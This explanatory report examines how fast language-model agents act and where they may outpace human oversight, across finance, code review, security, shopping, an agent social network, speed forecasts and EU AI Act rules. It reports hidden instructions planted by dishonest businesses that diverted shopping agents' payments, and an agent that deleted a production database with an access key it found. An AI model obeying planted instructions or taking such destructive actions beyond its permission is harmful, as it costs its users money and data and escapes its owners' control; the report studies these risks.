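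Finance is therefore likely to be among the first places where language-model agents affect one another too quickly for their owners to intervene, even though each agent takes seconds or minutes to decide. In 2026 agents were probably trading too little money to endanger a large market. Far less money could crash a thinly traded share or a minor cryptocurrency, which would also have fewer professional traders ready to buy when the agents sold.

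## Which other domains are close?

Other fields share some of the features that make finance suitable for fast agents. Five features largely determine how soon the agents in a field will outrun people:

- **Speed pays.** Somebody gains by acting sooner. Where nobody does, owners can slow their agents down at almost no cost, as the desk supplier could with an hour's wait.
- **The setting is machine-readable.** Software can read the situation and act on it directly, without screenshots or phone calls.
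- **Agents may act without approval.** If every action needs a person's consent, the queue for approval holds agents to a human pace.
- **Agents meet other agents.** One agent's output becomes another's input, so a mistake can grow without passing through a person.
- **Errors are hard to undo.** The sooner harm becomes permanent, the less time people have to intervene.

### Software

Programmers usually submit each change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change is added. Agents now write changes faster than colleagues can read them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's developers each submitted 51% more changes a month than a year earlier, and attributes more than 80% of the increase to agents. The changes had also roughly doubled in length, and the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

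Meta responded with RADAR, a system that approves low-risk code changes without human review. Suppose RACER, a Meta agent that does routine coding jobs, removes some unused code. RADAR first checks that, over the past 60 days, this type of job has caused no production incidents and people have reversed or rejected few of its changes. A statistical model then estimates how likely the new change is to cause an incident. The change must rank among the safest half of all changes if the job type is on an approved list, and among the safest fifth if it isn't. Next, a language model reviews the code and must rate its confidence that every part is harmless at least 8 out of 10. If the change also passes a set of automatic checks, it goes into Meta's code.

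RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes by the time of the paper and put 331,000 of them into use, at a rate that reached 25,000 a day. To keep up with that rate, Meta would need about 520 full-time reviewers spending ten minutes on each change.

Changes that RADAR reviewed caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. This is weaker evidence for automated review than it looks, because RADAR selects the changes least likely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would contain 40% of the harmful changes, so their incident rate would be about one thirteenth of the flagged group's before any review. The figures do show that Meta can find a large group of changes that rarely need a person.

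People at Meta still review the riskier changes. Engineers can pause RADAR for any type of job that causes an incident, and each type has a daily cap on changes, up to 2,000 for the types with the best records. Meta also releases new code to a few machines first, so engineers have a chance to withdraw it before it reaches everyone.

Other organisations are also starting to use AI to review code. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used open-source toolkit for machine learning, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from the project's maintainers. In November, Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review code. Smith's *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (2026) describes the queue of unreviewed changes as the new constraint on software teams.

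In public projects, many agent-written changes already go without human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that, among reviewed pull requests, other agents did a substantial part of the reviewing, and people often steered the agent instead of checking its code. These figures include small projects where little depends on the code, and some of the unreviewed changes may never have been accepted.

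Project owners seem to choose which changes to check. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), in projects that accept some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were accepted without review, but only 25% of their bug fixes were. For human programmers the share was between 8% and 14%, whatever the type of change. The study also found that review of agents' changes in public projects was becoming more common.

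The incentive to drop human approval is strong because people take so long to review work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that, in data from December 2024 to July 2025, pull requests from Claude Code waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review. An agent that takes a step every 8.3 seconds could complete nearly 5,500 steps in that time. Removing the wait would save far more time than making the agent's model ten times as fast.

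Programmers can easily reverse most mistakes in code because they keep every earlier version, but mistakes in running systems can be much harder to reverse. An AI agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, explains that the agent found an access key on the user's computer and sent a valid command to delete the storage volume. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours after a customer deleted them on its website, but it deleted them at once when the command came through its programming interface, which the agent used. Railway later recovered the data and, as Tom's Hardware reports, extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface, which gives customers two days to notice a mistaken deletion.

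### Computer security

Speed matters in computer security because an intruder wants to finish before anyone notices and a defender wants to stop the intrusion before it spreads. If an analyst takes ten minutes to examine an alert, an agent working at 8.3 seconds a step can take about 72 steps in that time. Defenders therefore have good reason to let software respond first, at least with actions they can undo, such as disconnecting a computer from the network. Waiting for the analyst could give the intruder time to steal data, which nobody can recall.

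In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva describe how two such systems might make each other more aggressive. One state's offensive agents might learn that more aggressive attacks succeed more often, while another state's defensive agents learn that striking back protects a network better than waiting. Without human oversight and rules for managing escalation, the two systems could end up in a conflict that neither government chose. This is a feedback loop like those in the trading examples, except that these agents attack each other.

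The scenario is plausible, but it is a thought experiment and does not show how quickly the escalation would unfold. The essay's stronger, practical point is that developers mostly test their own agents, and no framework requires them to test how agents from different companies interact. SIPRI's researchers propose neutral environments for such tests. Investigations can also be slow, as the Hugging Face incident showed, so a defender may have to contain an attack long before anyone understands it.

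### Buying and selling

The forty-chair negotiation depended on both the buyer and the supplier having agents. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market of this kind to see how well such agents would serve the customers. Each customer had an agent that could search for businesses, message the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The customers wanted either a meal from a Mexican restaurant or work from a building contractor. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

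The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. If a customer wants a dish that averages $11, at a restaurant with live music, the value is $22. Buying the dish for $9 at a restaurant with music scores 13, while buying it for $8 at one without music scores −8. The search results don't show which restaurants have music, so the agent has to ask.

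When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When agents had to search for themselves, the leading commercial models still did better than they would have by choosing the cheapest business with the right menu. So the conversations between agents helped by revealing facts missing from the listings.

Giving agents more options made their choices worse. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

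Some businesses also tried to cheat, with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, but GPT-4o and two small open models did not, and hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

The most important result for speed is that every model strongly favoured the first offer to arrive. Customers' agents accepted it in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but it was smaller in some conditions. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time, without waiting to compare it with others.

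In such a market, a business gains more from a faster agent than from a better product. In the earlier example, a supplier's agent took 24.2 seconds at standard speed and 3.6 seconds on the Ultrafast service. If the buyer takes the first acceptable offer, the faster supplier wins even when it charges more. The slower supplier can also buy faster hardware, or have its agent reason less before quoting a price. Either change shortens the exchange, and neither supplier can slow down alone without risking lost sales.

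The experiment probably overstates the harm to customers. Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses to test whether agents favour those near the top of a list. If the offers in the timing test were also identical, taking the first one left the customer no worse off. Scores did fall as lists grew longer, which suggests that haste can harm customers, but Bansal and colleagues offer haste only as a partial explanation for the drop. The models also date from 2025, and the agents used simple instructions and could not learn from earlier purchases.

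A market operator could remove most of the incentive to answer quickly with ordinary code. If the marketplace held all offers for 30 seconds and then delivered them together in random order, answering in 3.6 seconds would be no better than answering in 24.2.

### What shopping agents did in 2026

Orders from real shopping agents are growing quickly from a very low base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) covers orders that the company checks for fraud on behalf of online shops. Agents placed 197 times as many of these orders in the five days to 30 November 2026 as in the 2025 holiday season. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for purchases that people made directly. Forter does not give agents' share of all orders, and it sells services to shops that are preparing for agents, so the multiple is better evidence that agent orders are growing than that they are important.

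Other evidence suggests that the share is small. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain that found AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle a transaction for them. They have some reason for caution, because when Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the shopping trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

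These agents seldom deal with another language model. In the week of 23 November, 80% of agents' orders on Forter's network went through the shop's ordinary web pages, where the agent browses and pays as a person would. The other 20% used OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol or Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, which connect the agent directly to the shop's checkout software. In early September, 85% of orders used one of these protocols. Much of the change probably comes from Muse, an agent that Meta introduced that month, which uses web pages and soon accounted for about half of all agents' orders.

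An agent that shops through web pages works slowly, and it gains little from answering first because it has no other agent to bargain with. Amazon blocks other companies' shopping agents, while other retailers admit them to varying degrees, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

Payment systems are making it easier for agents to buy without asking each time. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It relies on *mandates*, digitally signed records of what a customer has authorised. A shop can check the signature without contacting the customer. OpenAI's Wallet appeared in November 2026 and lets agents pay by card within limits that the customer sets. With either system, customers can give permission in advance instead of approving each purchase, as they can with spending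 limits for trading agents.

How long a customer has to correct a mistake depends on the product. Most shops let customers return an unwanted television for weeks, but a restaurant may start cooking a few minutes after an order arrives, and a customer who books a non-refundable flight has no time. Forter's data include food deliveries, which average $119 an order, and travel, which averages $509.

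### Advertising already runs in milliseconds

Online advertising is a commercial market in which both sides are fully automated. When someone opens a web page, an advertising exchange typically invites bids for the empty space, picks a winner and delivers the advertisement within about a tenth of a second. Conventional programs make the bids. In a tenth of a second, GPT-5.6 Sol would generate five tokens at standard speed and 75 on the Ultrafast service, not counting network delay.

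These auctions passed the reaction threshold long ago, which causes little alarm because one mistaken bid costs a fraction of a cent. The danger lies in the campaign settings, and agents are more likely to enter advertising by choosing these than by placing bids. Suppose a program wins 1,000 auctions a second at $2 per thousand advertisements, spending $2 a second, or $7,200 an hour. If an agent targets the wrong country in the evening and nobody looks until twelve hours later, the mistake costs $86,400. A daily budget in the bidding program would limit the loss.

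### Moltbook, a social network of agents

Unlike shopping agents, which rarely meet other agents, agents on Moltbook interact only with each other. The site opened in January 2026 and, like Reddit, has communities where members post and comment. Only AI agents can post, though people set them up and can read everything. By 2 February the site claimed more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026).

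Far fewer agents took part. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments from the site's first six months. These came from 183,565 accounts, about an eighth of the sign-ups claimed in the first week, and only a quarter of those accounts ever commented. The median account posted or commented 2.5 times a day, compared with once a day on Reddit at a similar stage in 2008. Activity peaked in the second week and then fell, because many owners apparently tried the site and left.

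Together the agents on Moltbook still produced about 113,000 posts and comments a day, or 1.3 a second. If each were 50 words long, about 50 people would have to read full-time to keep up. A small team of moderators therefore couldn't read everything, even though a typical agent there writes very little.

Replies were fast but rare. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, studied 223,316 comments from the first week and found that only 9.6% received a direct reply. Among those that did, the median wait was 4.55 seconds, and 88% of replies came within 30 seconds. The averages hide large differences between communities:

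| Type of community | Comments | Received a reply | Median wait (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and casual | 189,765 | 10.95% | 4.5 |
| Technical | 8,396 | 1.7% | 104 |
| Philosophical | 5,831 | 1.8% | 103 |
| All, including others | 223,316 | 9.6% | 4.55 |

About 97% of all replies were in social and casual communities, so the 4.55-second figure mostly reflects small talk. Agents discussing technical subjects rarely replied, and when they did, they took nearly two minutes.

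Replies can also come quickly without any two agents having a fast conversation. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) explains that the software behind most of the agents wakes them to look at the site at intervals of at least four hours. If 25,000 agents, roughly the number in the first week, each woke once every four hours at random times, one would wake about every 0.6 seconds. A comment could therefore get a quick answer from whichever agent was awake, but the agent that wrote the comment would not see the answer for hours. Eziz found only a very weak four-hour cycle in overall activity, which fits agents waking at different times, but warns that scheduled batches of replies or the way the site ranks comments could produce the same pattern.

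Owners can change the schedule. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers woke their own Moltbook agents every 20 minutes, which gave each about 400 sessions in a week. Owners can also prompt an agent to post at any moment, so some of the apparent interaction between agents was people talking through them. *The Moltbook Illusion* tries to separate the two by measuring how regularly each account posts.

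Little of the activity on Moltbook was real exchange. In the first week, both agents replied to each other in only 1,621 of 162,430 pairs, or 1%. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites rates of 30% to 60% on Reddit, although studies measure this differently. The average Moltbook post drew five or six direct comments, but each of those drew only 0.15 replies on average, so discussions seldom went beyond one round. Di Ciocco and colleagues found the same pattern over six months, with agents commenting on others who never responded. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may be largely a thin imitation of human online behaviour, but also allows that agents might have social habits unlike ours.

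Putting many agents in one place is therefore not enough to make them interact quickly. Most of the agents had no task that depended on an answer, and their owners had little reason to pay for more frequent visits. A platform where agents competed for paid work would give the agents such tasks and their owners a reason to pay.

### How the domains compare

The ratings below are judgements about language-model agents in late 2026. Software comes closest to finance because companies already let agents approve one another's work at scale. Its safeguards are better than finance's, since engineers can reverse most code changes and release them gradually. Computer security could move faster than either, but there is too little public evidence to say how often attacking and defending agents already meet. Commerce would quickly rise in the ratings if shops gave their own agents the power to bargain,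 because the Magentic experiment suggests that faster agents would then have an advantage.

| Domain | Speed pays | Machine-readable | No approval needed | Agents meet agents | Hard to undo | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | High | High | Medium | Medium, through prices | High | Nearest to intervention; conventional programs are past reaction |
| Software | Medium | High | Medium to high | Medium, mostly within one company | Low for code, high for live data | Past reading; past intervention in cases such as PocketOS |
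| Computer security | High | High | Medium | Unclear | High for stolen data | Nearest to intervention |
| Commerce and advertising | Low in shops, high in advertising | Medium in shops, high in advertising | Low to medium | Low | Low to medium | Nearest to intervention for final sales; advertising programs are past reaction |
| Agent platforms | Low | High | High | High, but mostly one-way | Low | Past reading |

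## When will it become routine, and what could delay it?

In most of these fields, a language-model agent still takes seconds or minutes to answer another agent. Forecasters have predicted how quickly models will speed up, and some of their predictions can now be checked against the speeds of 2026.

### What forecasters expected

Three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Berkeley machine-learning researcher Steinhardt (2023) forecast how fast the large models of 2030 would run in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*. He compared their speed with that of human thought, which he put at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. At the time, GPT-4 generated 493 tokens a minute, almost the same rate.

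His median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, or 42 tokens a second, with even odds that the speed would fall between half and twenty times human speed. He expected better hardware and software to make models faster and growing model size to make them slower, and was very unsure which effect would be larger. He settled on five partly because he thought more speed would bring little practical benefit.

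Leading models passed his median forecast four years early. GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed of 54 tokens a second is 6.5 times the human rate he used. Claude Opus 4.8 ran at 66 tokens a second in July 2026, or eight times that rate, according to *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026). His view of the benefits makes sense for a person reading in a chat window, but an agent waiting for an offer can benefit from speeds too fast for anyone to read.

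Steinhardt also argued that an operator could speed up a model by spreading it over more chips. Cutting the machine's total output by a factor of k would make each reply k² times as fast. With k at 5, a model running at five times human speed would reach 125 times human speed, or about 1,040 tokens a second. Kimi K2.6 reached 981 tokens a second in May 2026, but it ran on Cerebras hardware. On ordinary chips, extra speed costs much more than Steinhardt's rule implies. Under the rule, going from 107 to 189 tokens a second should raise the cost per token by a third, but Erdil put the increase at about 260-fold for Llama 3 70B.

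To estimate how many copies a developer could run, Steinhardt compared the computing needed to train a model with the computing needed to use it:

years of work = training operations / (operations per token × tokens a person thinks in a year)

GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train and uses 3.5 × 10¹¹ to generate each token, so its training compute could have generated about 900 billion tokens, equivalent to 3,400 years of human thought. He expected training compute to grow 33,000-fold by 2030. The best size for a model grows with the square root of its training compute, so the years of thought would also grow with the square root, or about 180-fold. He multiplied the result by four because GPT-3 was larger than the best size for its training compute, which gives 2.5 million years. He then lowered this to 1.8 million, mainly because developers might run out of training data. A developer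 with that much hardware could run about 1.5 million copies at human speed.

Those copies would write 12.5 million tokens a second, about 30 times the output of the Navier–Stokes run. But that run used only part of OpenAI's hardware, so it doesn't show how close the company is to the forecast.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* makes bolder assumptions about speed. It supports a scenario, published in 2025, in which AI takes over AI research. In that scenario, the leading company runs 300,000 copies of its AI at 230 tokens a second each in early 2027, and 600,000 at 430 by the end of that year. The forecasters had to weigh speed against the number of copies. A thousand of the forecast's hypothetical chips could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Each copy in the second option is 30 times as fast, but together they produce a fifteenth as much text. The forecasters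 chose a point in between and say this choice is speculation.

The table converts these speeds into the time needed to write 188 tokens, the median output of a model call on the commercial platform that Zheng and colleagues studied.

| Forecast or service | Date | Tokens a second | Time to write 188 tokens (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, median | 2030 | 42 | 4.5 |
| Steinhardt, with output cut fivefold | 2030 | 1,040 | 0.2 |
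| AI 2027 | Early 2027 | 230 | 0.8 |
| AI 2027 | Late 2027 | 430 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 2026 | 54 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 2026 | 750 | 0.3 |

Early 2027 is only weeks away, and an average of 230 tokens a second looks high. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents averaged 41, though that includes the time they spent waiting for tools.

A newer forecast from Epoch AI covers the number of agents rather than their speed. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that, by an upper estimate, nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

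### What the trend in speed can tell us

A company can always get faster output by choosing a weaker model, so a useful trend has to hold ability constant. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* does this by tracking the speed of models that reach a given score on its tests. It measures speed over the whole request, including queueing and prefill before the first token. A second series gives the minutes a model takes per task. This is more relevant to agents because it also reflects how much the model writes, but it leaves out the time tools take.

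On the first trend, the firm's founders, Hill-Smith and Cameron (2025), said in their talk *Trends Across the AI Frontier* that GPT-4 ran at about 40 tokens a second in 2023 and that models of similar ability had since passed 300. That is 7.5 times as fast in about two years, or 2.7 times a year. They credit mixture-of-experts models, more capable small models, better software and newer chips.

This is good evidence that a task a 2023 model could do gets much faster each year. But the growth rate depends heavily on the choice of measurements. Steinhardt timed GPT-4 at 8 tokens a second in April 2023, and a commenter on his forecast noted that the November version ran at about 50 soon after release and later slowed to 20. Starting from 8 tokens a second, speed grew more than fivefold a year. The end point is just as uncertain. In October 2024, months before the talk, Willison had shown Cerebras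 running Llama 3.1 70B, a model roughly comparable to the original GPT-4, at 2,000 tokens a second.

Customers also tend to switch to more capable models, which offsets much of the gain in speed. Leading models on standard services ran at 54 to 70 tokens a second in 2026, not far above the 40 that Hill-Smith and Cameron remember for GPT-4.

Newer models also write more. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025) estimates, very roughly, that reasoning multiplies the tokens per query by ten and that agents make twenty requests for every one a chatbot made. The extra reasoning tokens alone would more than cancel a 7.5-fold gain in speed. According to the talk transcribed in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, many office tasks now take an agent 20 to 100 turns.

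Developers may use any further gains in speed in the same way. In an example from Hill-Smith and Cameron, an agent that makes 30 calls in a row needs five minutes at ten seconds a call and 30 seconds at one second a call. They suggest that a developer might use the time saved to make 100 calls. The task would then take 100 seconds, so it would run only three times as fast even though each call was ten times as fast.

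A faster model can also lose time through its mistakes. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* describes a software team that ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own machines. The model produced about 185 tokens a second, 2.8 times the speed of Claude Opus 4.8. It scores only slightly lower than Opus on general tests, but its code had more defects and needed more rounds of repair, and the team saved finished changes less often. The study did not time whole tasks, so it doesn't show that they took longer.

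### Who gets fast inference

OpenAI limits access to its fastest service. Its *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* says that capacity is limited and that the company will choose customers based on availability and how well their work suits the service. Suggested uses include commerce, financial research and security response, where an early answer can be valuable.

Faster output also costs more. Willison reported that when Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged $150 per million output tokens instead of $25 for about 2.5 times the speed. A 1,200-token reply from a supplier's agent would cost 18 cents instead of 3. Over twelve messages the difference is $1.80, which is trivial in a sale of forty chairs but might exceed the profit on a paperback. High prices therefore mainly keep fast agents out of small transactions. For large ones, getting access is probably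 a bigger obstacle than price.

Cerebras expects the shortage to last. In *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, Talpade (2026) calls demand for fast inference "insatiable" and uses Goldman Sachs estimates to show demand for inference growing 24-fold from 2026 to 2030, while data-centre capacity grows only 2.2-fold. Cerebras sells fast inference and wants other companies to install its systems, so it benefits if customers believe capacity is short.

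The comparison also makes the gap look wider than it is, because a data centre of the same size can produce more tokens each year as chips and software improve. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If agent capacity kept growing at that pace, it would grow 24-fold in just over two years. But most of this capacity is for ordinary speeds, and demand may grow too. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, demand depends on what models learn to do and how widely people adopt them, and both are hard to predict.

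Cerebras's engineering should ease the shortage. The company moved prefill to AMD graphics chips so that its wafers could handle only decode. In a test of about four hours, this raised output per megawatt fivefold on GPT-OSS-120B without slowing generation. Cerebras plans to use the arrangement across hundreds of megawatts by the end of 2027. The gain may not carry over to much larger models, but the plan suggests that fast inference will not stay limited to selected customers for long.

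### Slower service for agents

Even with enough hardware, a provider might prefer to serve agents slowly. Today's serving software follows targets designed for people, who want the first word within a second or two and then a steady flow of text. In *Human-less LLM Serving*, Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much total output a machine loses by meeting these targets.

Processing a long input (prefill) could freeze every reply already in progress. The software therefore splits the input into chunks and generates tokens for other users between them. But the chips have to read the model's weights again for each chunk, so an input of about 65,000 tokens takes 8 reads with chunks of 8,192 tokens and 128 reads with chunks of 512. Smaller chunks shorten the pauses in other users' replies but reduce the machine's total output.

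The researchers ran Qwen2.5 32B on eight Nvidia H20 chips, with many agents, each sending a new request as soon as its previous one finished.

| Length of input (tokens) | Output without limits (tokens a second) | Output with the smallest chunks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 6,400 | 5,440 | 15% |
| 32,000 | 5,820 | 3,490 | 40% |
| 64,000 | 5,130 | 2,050 | 60% |

With chunks of 8,192 tokens, which Lian and colleagues treat as normal for commercial services, the loss on the longest inputs was only 17%. It fell below 2% when requests arrived at a human pace, because the machine then had spare capacity. Lian and colleagues mention losses of 60% to 93%, but the higher figures in that range come from other people's work. Their own system, which ignores human comfort by design, produced only 5.3% more than standard software.

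Real agents would probably gain less than the largest losses in the test suggest. The test forced the machine to process long inputs. In the coding logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, a typical step had fewer than 900 new tokens, which fit into one or two chunks whatever the chunk size. Lian and colleagues accept that reusing stored input would reduce the effect.

Dropping the targets set for human users also doesn't necessarily slow agents down. With 128 agents sharing the machine, each averaged 40 tokens a second without limits and 33 with normal chunks. Long jobs would finish sooner without limits, though individual replies would arrive less regularly.

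The savings from large batches give providers a stronger reason to serve agents slowly. An agent that reviews contracts overnight can run slowly, and its owner will welcome the lower price. But when two agents negotiate, the purchasing agent has to wait for replies even if no person does. Providers will probably offer a cheap, slow service for most agent work and a fast one for exchanges where somebody gains by answering first.

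### Limits set by platforms and law

Platforms can slow agents by limiting how often each account may send a message. If a marketplace allowed each account one message every ten seconds, a negotiation with six messages from each side would take at least 50 seconds, however fast the chips running the agents were. A platform can also block agents, as Amazon does with other companies' shopping agents.

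Both measures require the platform to recognise an agent, which is hard when the agent uses a shop's ordinary web pages, as most agents did on Forter's network in November 2026. An owner might also get around a limit by running several agents under different accounts. Limits work best where every participant has to prove its identity, as on a stock exchange.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much. Oversight measures should match the system's risk and autonomy.

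Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no speed limit and doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A developer could argue that a stop button is enough for a fast agent, while a regulator could reply that oversight isn't effective if the agent finishes before anyone can press the button.

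The Act originally applied these rules to its main list of high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The rules cover only some uses of agents. An agent that screens job applicants would need effective oversight, because the list includes hiring. The list also includes decisions about consumer credit, but not buying furniture or trading shares.

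### Who can afford to wait?

A supplier that has a person check each order before replying will catch some mistakes but lose some customers to faster competitors. Leaving out the reviewer's wages, waiting pays if

share of orders lost × profit per order < chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake × chance of catching it

Suppose a supplier makes £200 on each order, and one order in a thousand contains a mistake that costs £5,000. A reviewer who catches three quarters of these mistakes saves an average of £3.75 per order. Waiting for the review is worthwhile only if the delay loses the supplier less than about 2% of its orders. In a market like the Magentic Marketplace simulation, where agents strongly favoured the first offer, a slow supplier would lose far more, but it might lose almost none if its competitors all had to wait too.

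A supplier can stay slower than its competitors if its customers have few alternatives or don't mind waiting. It can also reply at once with a provisional offer and have a person confirm it within the hour. This works until a competitor makes an equally good offer that is binding immediately.

The operator of a marketplace is in a stronger position because it can impose the same delay on all its customers without anyone's agreement, though it can't stop them from trading elsewhere. IEX, an American stock exchange, holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds so that the fastest traders can't exploit prices that are slightly out of date. It has kept this delay for years while other exchanges compete on speed, but it handles only a few percent of US share trading.

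Regulators can act alone when businesses can't easily leave their territory. EU law already lets consumers cancel most online purchases within 14 days, however quickly an agent placed the order, and foreign shops have to accept this if they want to sell to EU consumers. A national rule for crypto trading would be much easier to avoid, since traders can move to a platform abroad.

### Possible dates

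Selected companies can already buy access to models that write a short reply in under a second. If Cerebras carries out its plans, many more companies will have that access by the end of 2027. At the speeds AI 2027 assumes, a leading company's own research agents would also write this fast that year. These dates account only for text generation, so tool use, queueing and prefill (processing the input) could still make a whole exchange take more than a second.

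The data for standard services are too inconsistent to give a useful date. To write 188 tokens in half a second, a model has to generate 376 a second, compared with about 60 for leading models in mid-2026. If speed keeps growing as it has since Steinhardt's measurement of GPT-4 in April 2023, standard services will reach that speed around 2029. If the calculation instead starts from the 40 tokens a second that Hill-Smith and Cameron give for 2023, the date is about 2040.

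None of these forecasters predicts when owners will let agents make binding deals unattended. Owners could do so before chips get faster. Robinhood's customers can already change a setting to let their agents trade without approval.
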